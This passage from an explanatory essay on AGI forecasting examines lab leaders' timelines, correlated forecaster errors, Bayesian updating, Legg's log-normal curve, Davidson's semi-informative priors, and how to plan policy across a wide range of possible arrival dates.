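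The disagreement about AGI is therefore not simply between industry and everyone else. But an industry professional on the panel may work for a company that only uses AI, and so have far less to gain from short timelines than the head of a leading lab. The comparison between professions is also from 2025, before the events that led several forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Separating the staff of leading AI companies from others in industry would better test both selection and inside knowledge.

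### When agreement is one opinion repeated

The heads of several rival companies all expect AGI within a few years, but their agreement is weak evidence because many of them have worked together and learned from the same results. Amodei worked at OpenAI under Altman and co-wrote its 2020 paper on scaling laws. Demis Hassabis has cited his co-founder Legg's old prediction when explaining his own. If the evidence they share is misleading, their forecasts could all be wrong for the same reason.

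Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to be similar. Kahneman and Klein observe that people tend to be most confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and much of it repeats the same thing. A leader who sees 20 benchmarks rise together may count them as 20 reasons to expect AGI soon, though one improvement in training could have caused most of the gains.

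Independent measurements would help, but the companies are involved in many of those too. Sarma and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. In another case, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

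Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is hard to achieve, even for RAND. The researchers disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their study, with humans directing the work and checking the facts.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. If investors and researchers believe it is close, more money and talent go into building it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry began using it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that failed to keep pace with it would fall behind.

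A leader's forecast can help bring about what it predicts, which makes it harder to judge the leader's insight. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. If AGI arrives in 2028 after leaders' predictions have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, the predictions will have been accurate, but partly because people acted on them.

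A frightening forecast could also delay AGI by persuading governments or companies to slow down. Belief and money also have limits. Chipmakers in Moore's time had a good idea of how to fit more components on a chip, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI learn a job over months as a person does, and a larger budget will help only if someone finds out.

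## How far should past misses change your estimate?

A company leader who predicts AGI soon may have good evidence, a motive for saying so, or both. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, lets us account for the motive without discarding the forecast. To apply it, we compare how often a forecaster says "soon" when something is near with how often they say it when it isn't.

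### What "soon" is worth from different people

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and a leader says "soon" 90% of the time when a development is near and 60% of the time when it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. Out of 1,000 developments, 200 would be near, and the leader would say "soon" for about 180 of them and about 480 of the other 800. Of those 660 predictions, 180, or 27%, would be right. Hearing the leader say "soon" should therefore raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 27%.

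A more selective forecaster says "soon" 60% of the time when a development is near and 15% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 cases, 200 of them near, that gives 120 correct predictions of "soon" and 120 false alarms, so the reader should move to 50%. This forecaster misses more near developments than the leader does, but their "soon" is stronger evidence because they raise fewer false alarms. Someone who always says "soon" is right in 200 of the 1,000 cases, so their prediction leaves the reader at the original 20%.

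| Forecaster (illustrative) | Says "soon" when it is near | Says "soon" when it isn't | Estimate after "soon" | Estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic leader | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Selective forecaster | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Person who always says "soon" | 100% | 100% | 20% | – |

The last column shows that an enthusiast's forecast is most informative when it goes against their usual view. If a leader who nearly always expects AGI soon announced that it was 20 years away, that would be a stronger reason to lower your estimate than the same announcement from the selective forecaster.

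The calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The leader's two rates have a ratio of 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), and multiplying the odds by that ratio gives 1.5 to 4, or 27%. The selective forecaster's ratio is 4, which gives 4 to 4, or 50%. Statisticians call this ratio the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of evidence.

You can't work out that ratio from a hit rate alone. The leader in the example is wrong 73% of the time, but their predictions are still informative because random guesses would be right only 20% of the time. A forecaster who matched that 20% would tell the reader nothing. To work out someone's false-alarm rate, you need a list of things that did not happen soon and what the person said about each. Scorecards of famous predictions leave out every occasion when a leader expected nothing and kept quiet. Panels such as LEAP are more useful here because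 they ask everyone the same questions.

### Stretching the date

You can also use a record to correct the predicted date. If leaders' predictions have delay ratios of one to three, as Todd found for recent ones, a forecast of two years becomes two to six years. Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035.

That stretches the rule a long way beyond its evidence. Todd's version concerns things that leaders said would happen in six months. The same record fits a different rule equally well, that leaders' predictions come true up to a year late:

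| Prediction | If delays grow with the wait (one to three times as long) | If delays stay the same (up to one year late) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Two years | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Ten years | 10 to 30 years | 10 to 11 years |

Which column to use depends on what causes the delays. Testing and releasing a finished model may take a few extra months no matter how far ahead someone predicted it. But if leaders overlook some of the problems they will have to solve, longer projects will have more of these problems and longer delays.

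AGI might not fit either column. A prediction about the next six months often concerns a model that already exists inside the company, whereas AGI may need an ability that nobody yet knows how to build. Average delay ratios also leave out predictions that never come true.

The estimate also depends on how you average past misses. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, suggests that a forecaster is about as likely to predict twice the actual number of years as half of it. On that assumption, ratios of 2 and ½ should cancel out. They do in a geometric mean (the square root of their product), but not in an ordinary average.

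Choosing between an ordinary average and a geometric mean can reverse the conclusion. The delay ratio was about 4 for the 1957 prediction about computer chess and about 0.06 for AI researchers' 2024 prediction about a major open problem in mathematics. The ordinary average of these ratios is about 2, which suggests that events take twice as long as people expect, while the geometric mean is about 0.5, which suggests that they take half as long. Two predictions this different are no basis for a correction factor, but a longer list would raise the same problem.

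### How much five predictions can show

In September, AI Forecast Ledger counted one hit in five settled predictions. That is a hit rate of 20%, but with so few cases, the true rate could be very different.

Someone with no prior opinion might treat every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *h* hits in *n* predictions, the expected hit rate is then (*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). One hit in five gives 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. This is above 20% because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. The 90% interval runs from about 6% to 58%, so the ledger's record is consistent with a group that is nearly always wrong or one that is right more than half the time.

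The same proportion of hits in a larger sample would be far more informative. Twenty hits in 100 would give an average of 21% and an interval of about 14 to 27%. The heads of AI companies had no hits in three predictions on the ledger, which gives an average of 20% and an interval of about 1 to 53%.

A few new results could change the estimate substantially. The ledger listed six open predictions and rated three as on track, including one that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029. If those three come true before any others are settled, the record will be four out of eight, and the average will rise from 29% to 50%.

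The formula also treats every prediction as a draw from the same pool. The ledger contains famous predictions by several people about very different subjects, so even a narrow interval would describe famous predictions in general rather than any one person's next forecast.

### Fifteen years on Legg's curve

A forecast that covers many years changes as those years pass, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Shane Legg's 2011 forecast was precise enough to show how.

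His log-normal curve had a median wait of 15.9 years. In a log-normal, the mean divided by the mode equals *e* to the power 1.5σ², where σ measures the spread. His mean was 17 years and his mode was 14, so σ is about 0.36.

This curve puts about 43% of its probability before December 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, the remaining 57.2% must be rescaled to total 100%. About 7.6% of the original probability falls between early December 2026 and the end of 2027, so the chance of AGI before 2028 would be 7.6 ÷ 57.2, or about 13%. The new median would be mid-2031.

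Legg's provisional estimate in November was 65%, or odds of 1.86 to 1. Getting there from odds of about 0.15 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 12, so he would need evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. That ratio is three times the one for the selective forecaster's "soon".

Some of this change happened before 2026. At the end of 2025, the curve would have given about a 33% chance by the end of 2028, but The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* puts Legg's estimate at 50%. The curve may also have been too narrow from the start. Legg's emailed estimates from the same period left a 10% chance of a date after 2050. They fit a wider log-normal, which would now give only about 7% before 2028 and a median in 2036. With either curve, his 65% rests mainly on what he has learned since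 2011. His consistency over the years counts in favour of his judgement, but it doesn't support the new estimate.

### Seventy years without AGI

A much more pessimistic calculation starts from the founding of AI research in 1956. It uses the rule of succession, the same formula that turned one hit in five into 2 ÷ 7. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule to work out how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 ÷ 72 chance, or about 1.4%, that AGI will arrive in the next year. The cumulative chance would not reach 50% until 2097.

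In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) finds this use of the rule badly flawed. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Counting in months instead of years, which changes nothing about AI, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson addresses this by starting with a more sensible chance of success in the first year. He bases it on how long other ambitious research projects took and how rarely a technology transforms work and society. Eleven major scientific and technological efforts took a median of 75 years to complete, although this leaves out projects that never succeeded. He settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, and considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable.

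With that starting point, the chance of AGI in the next year after 70 years of failure is 1 ÷ (300 + 70), or about 0.27%. The failures have lowered the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth. So, as Davidson also concludes, anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must base most of that doubt on something other than the failures.

His estimates rose by a factor of two to four when he counted researchers' work or computing power instead of years. The number of AI researchers has grown by about 11% a year, so much of the work ever done on AI is recent, and a year in the 2020s counts for more than a year in the 1960s. Combining several methods, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. He defined AGI as able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, so these figures are too low for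 minimal AGI.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called it "useless" because AI research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. That is a fair objection to treating AI research as a series of trials. But a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is also a way to express the belief that AGI would take about 300 years to become more likely than not, and people can hold that belief without treating each year as a trial.

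The more important limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out other evidence about how close AGI is. He asks what someone should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only how much effort researchers had put in and that AGI had not arrived. Someone who knows only that no bus has come for 70 minutes should give a low chance to one coming in the next minute, but they should give a higher chance if they can see the bus at the end of the street.

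In 2021, direct evidence of what AI could do counted against AGI in the near future. Davidson's examples of things AI was nowhere near doing included writing a novel and conducting scientific research. AI has since produced major mathematical proofs, so part of that evidence now counts in favor of AGI in the near future, though AI still can't learn a job over months as people do.

Getting from Laplace's 1.4% to Legg's 65% takes a likelihood ratio of about 130. Three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, would almost be enough (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), but it is hard to find three that are independent.

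### Ten forecasters or one?

Ten people who predict AGI by 2028 may provide less evidence than ten independent forecasters would, because they may all be relying on the same few facts. If the errors of *n* forecasters are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. With a thousand forecasters and the same correlation, it is still less than 1.25.

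Treating leaders' opinions as independent can lead to extreme confidence. Ten leaders who each have the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example would then multiply the odds by 58 (1.5 to the power 10), moving a reader from 20% to about 94%. If the ten count as 1.2 leaders, the reader ends at about 29%. That figure is approximate, because the formula concerns averages of dates, but it is much closer to the truth than 94%.

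Adding one forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise the count from 1.2 to 2.2. A reader who has already heard from several lab leaders would therefore learn more from one well-informed outsider than from any number of more lab leaders.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that people share their errors, since ten people who each measure the same table will also agree. Nobody can directly calculate how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI dates are, because nobody knows those errors yet, but recent forecasts about mathematics offer a hint. Superforecasters, researchers and Todd disagreed about a great deal, yet all of them expected far too little progress. Their errors seem to have had a common cause, which suggests that even a group of people with different jobs may contain fewer independent opinions than it appears to.

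### What the end of 2027 can settle

If minimal AGI arrives before 2028, that will be only modest evidence for trusting Legg over more cautious forecasters, though many people will conclude that he was right and they were wrong. A forecaster who gave it a 65% chance and one who gave it 40% both thought it could easily happen, so its arrival would favour the first by only 65 to 40, or about 1.6 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then put about 62% of that trust in the first and 38% in the second. If minimal AGI doesn't arrive by then, the outcome favours the second forecaster by 60 to 35, or about 1.7 to 1.

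Brier scores make the difference look larger. After a success, the first forecaster would score 0.12 and the second 0.36, which is three times as bad. But each score depends on a single outcome, which is partly luck. If the first forecaster's 65% were exactly right, it would take about 24 separate questions like this one to give 20 to 1 evidence in that forecaster's favour, and minimal AGI will arrive only once.

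The outcome can provide much stronger evidence about extreme forecasts. Minimal AGI arriving before 2028 would favour Legg's 65% over Laplace's 1.4% by about 47 to 1, while its not arriving by then would favour Laplace's figure by less than 3 to 1. Anyone who thinks near-term AGI is almost impossible would therefore lose much more credibility if it arrived than they would gain if it didn't.

### Two records that point in opposite directions

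Most early predictions of AGI were for dates that were too soon, which is a reason to move a 2028 forecast later. But most forecasts of particular AI achievements since 2021 have been too late, which is a reason to move the 2028 forecast earlier.

The early predictions at least concerned the right kind of event. AGI requires every ability on a long list, so it arrives only when the last of them does. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match the best mathematicians in 2030 and to learn a job as people do in 2033, and therefore predicts AGI in 2033. If AI reaches the mathematics milestone in 2026 instead, that forecast is four years off, but the AGI date may still be right.

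The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in an interview that 80,000 Hours (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect results on a benchmark, but nobody can tell from this whether one more layer of ability remains to be mastered, or ten. Ord also points out that an AI learning to run a café through the trial-and-error training that works in mathematics would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

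Sarma and colleagues doubt that accuracy on short-term, precise questions carries over to long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters are practised at forecasting, but neither group has the other's expertise, and there are no data on which kind matters more for predicting AGI.

The recent record offers better evidence. It covers many questions with written criteria and known outcomes, whereas the early record consists largely of predictions by a few confident founders who had no trend to measure. The recent record also includes predictions by people who are forecasting AGI now. Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Someone who was that wrong about mathematics, a subject with plenty of data, could be just as wrong about how soon AI will learn on the job. Faster progress on milestones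 could also bring the missing abilities sooner, if it helps researchers work on them.

So the value of the recent record depends on whether the methods that worked on earlier abilities will also work on the remaining ones. Using Laplace's rule from 2020, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one obstacle remained. If three independent obstacles remained, AI would have to overcome all three, and the chance would be 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The result would be the same if AI had already overcome 997 of 1,000 obstacles, because the calculation treats each obstacle as unrelated to the rest. Davidson calls that assumption aggressive. If one general method has overcome 997 obstacles, it will probably help with the last three.

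Since 2025, visual reasoning, one of the weaknesses Legg named, seems to have improved a great deal with more training, as he expected, which supports using the recent record. Learning on the job has improved much less, which is a reason for caution. An estimate should therefore take both the recent record and the past misses into account.

The early failures should also count against some methods more than others. Davidson compares two theories, one of which gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by now and the other 1%. A reader who began by trusting them equally should reduce their trust in the first from 50% to about 17%, because it made the absence of AGI unlikely. Simon's and Minsky's reasoning resembles the first theory. Legg's 2011 curve gave AGI a 43% chance of arriving by now, so against the same 1% rival, trust in it would fall only from 50% to 37%. The failures of the 1960s and 1970s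 don't reduce trust in Legg's curve, since it gave no probability to AGI arriving in those years.

Past misses in both directions are mainly a reason to widen the range of an estimate, because the errors don't cancel out. Suppose someone predicts at the end of 2026 that AGI is three years away, and a reader thinks the true wait is equally likely to be one, three or nine years. The middle date is still the end of 2029, but the possibilities now run from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035.

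### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord reaches the same conclusion by arguing that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Even people famous for short timelines have wide ranges. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

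Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, a much more demanding standard than minimal AGI. He also gave these numbers before METR's report and the autumn's other news. Disagreement is a good reason for a wide range, but a weaker one when some people have newer or better information than others.

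A wide range of possible dates doesn't excuse inaction. Ord likens a minister who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is almost here.

Many decisions don't require an exact probability, and arguing about the date is useful only when the competing estimates would lead to different decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million, prevents $20 million of damage if minimal AGI arrives before 2028, and is otherwise useless. It is worth buying if the chance is above 5%, so someone who believes Legg's 65% and someone who believes the 13% from his old curve should both buy it. If it costs $10 million, the chance has to be above 50%, so only the person who believes 65% should buy it.

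People with different forecasts can agree on a policy. For example, Patel says that Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose forecasts differ, both think it makes no sense to antagonise China if the world will need a global treaty on superintelligence.

Sarma and colleagues weigh the arguments for and against giving extra weight to early dates. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and ways of testing AI that are useful in the meantime. But rushed rules could favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the discoveries that such rules prevent. The argument from catastrophe can also justify almost any precaution if taken to extremes. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer measures that would be worthwhile on any date, such as technical expertise in government.

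They time other measures to the evidence. Security rules should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to build the systems to deliver it years in advance.

Long projects are harder to judge. Ord thinks governments give too little attention to early dates, while people who already work on AI safety may give them too much. He estimates that the risk of AGI arriving before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth, or even by half. If the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a short one, it is still worth five to eight times as much. If AGI arriving first would make the long project worthless, the two projects would have equal expected value only if AGI had a 90% chance of arriving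 within the five years.

Ord thinks different people can prepare for different arrival dates, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. In his view, someone who can achieve something useful this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. The later AGI arrives, the more the world will have changed. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and high unemployment, so a plan built around the labs and politicians of 2026 could be useless.

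Plans that cover a range of dates also need signs that it is time to revise them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They don't want either to trigger an automatic response, because experts will argue about what a threshold means when AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that researchers expected to stay useful for years, but none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically.
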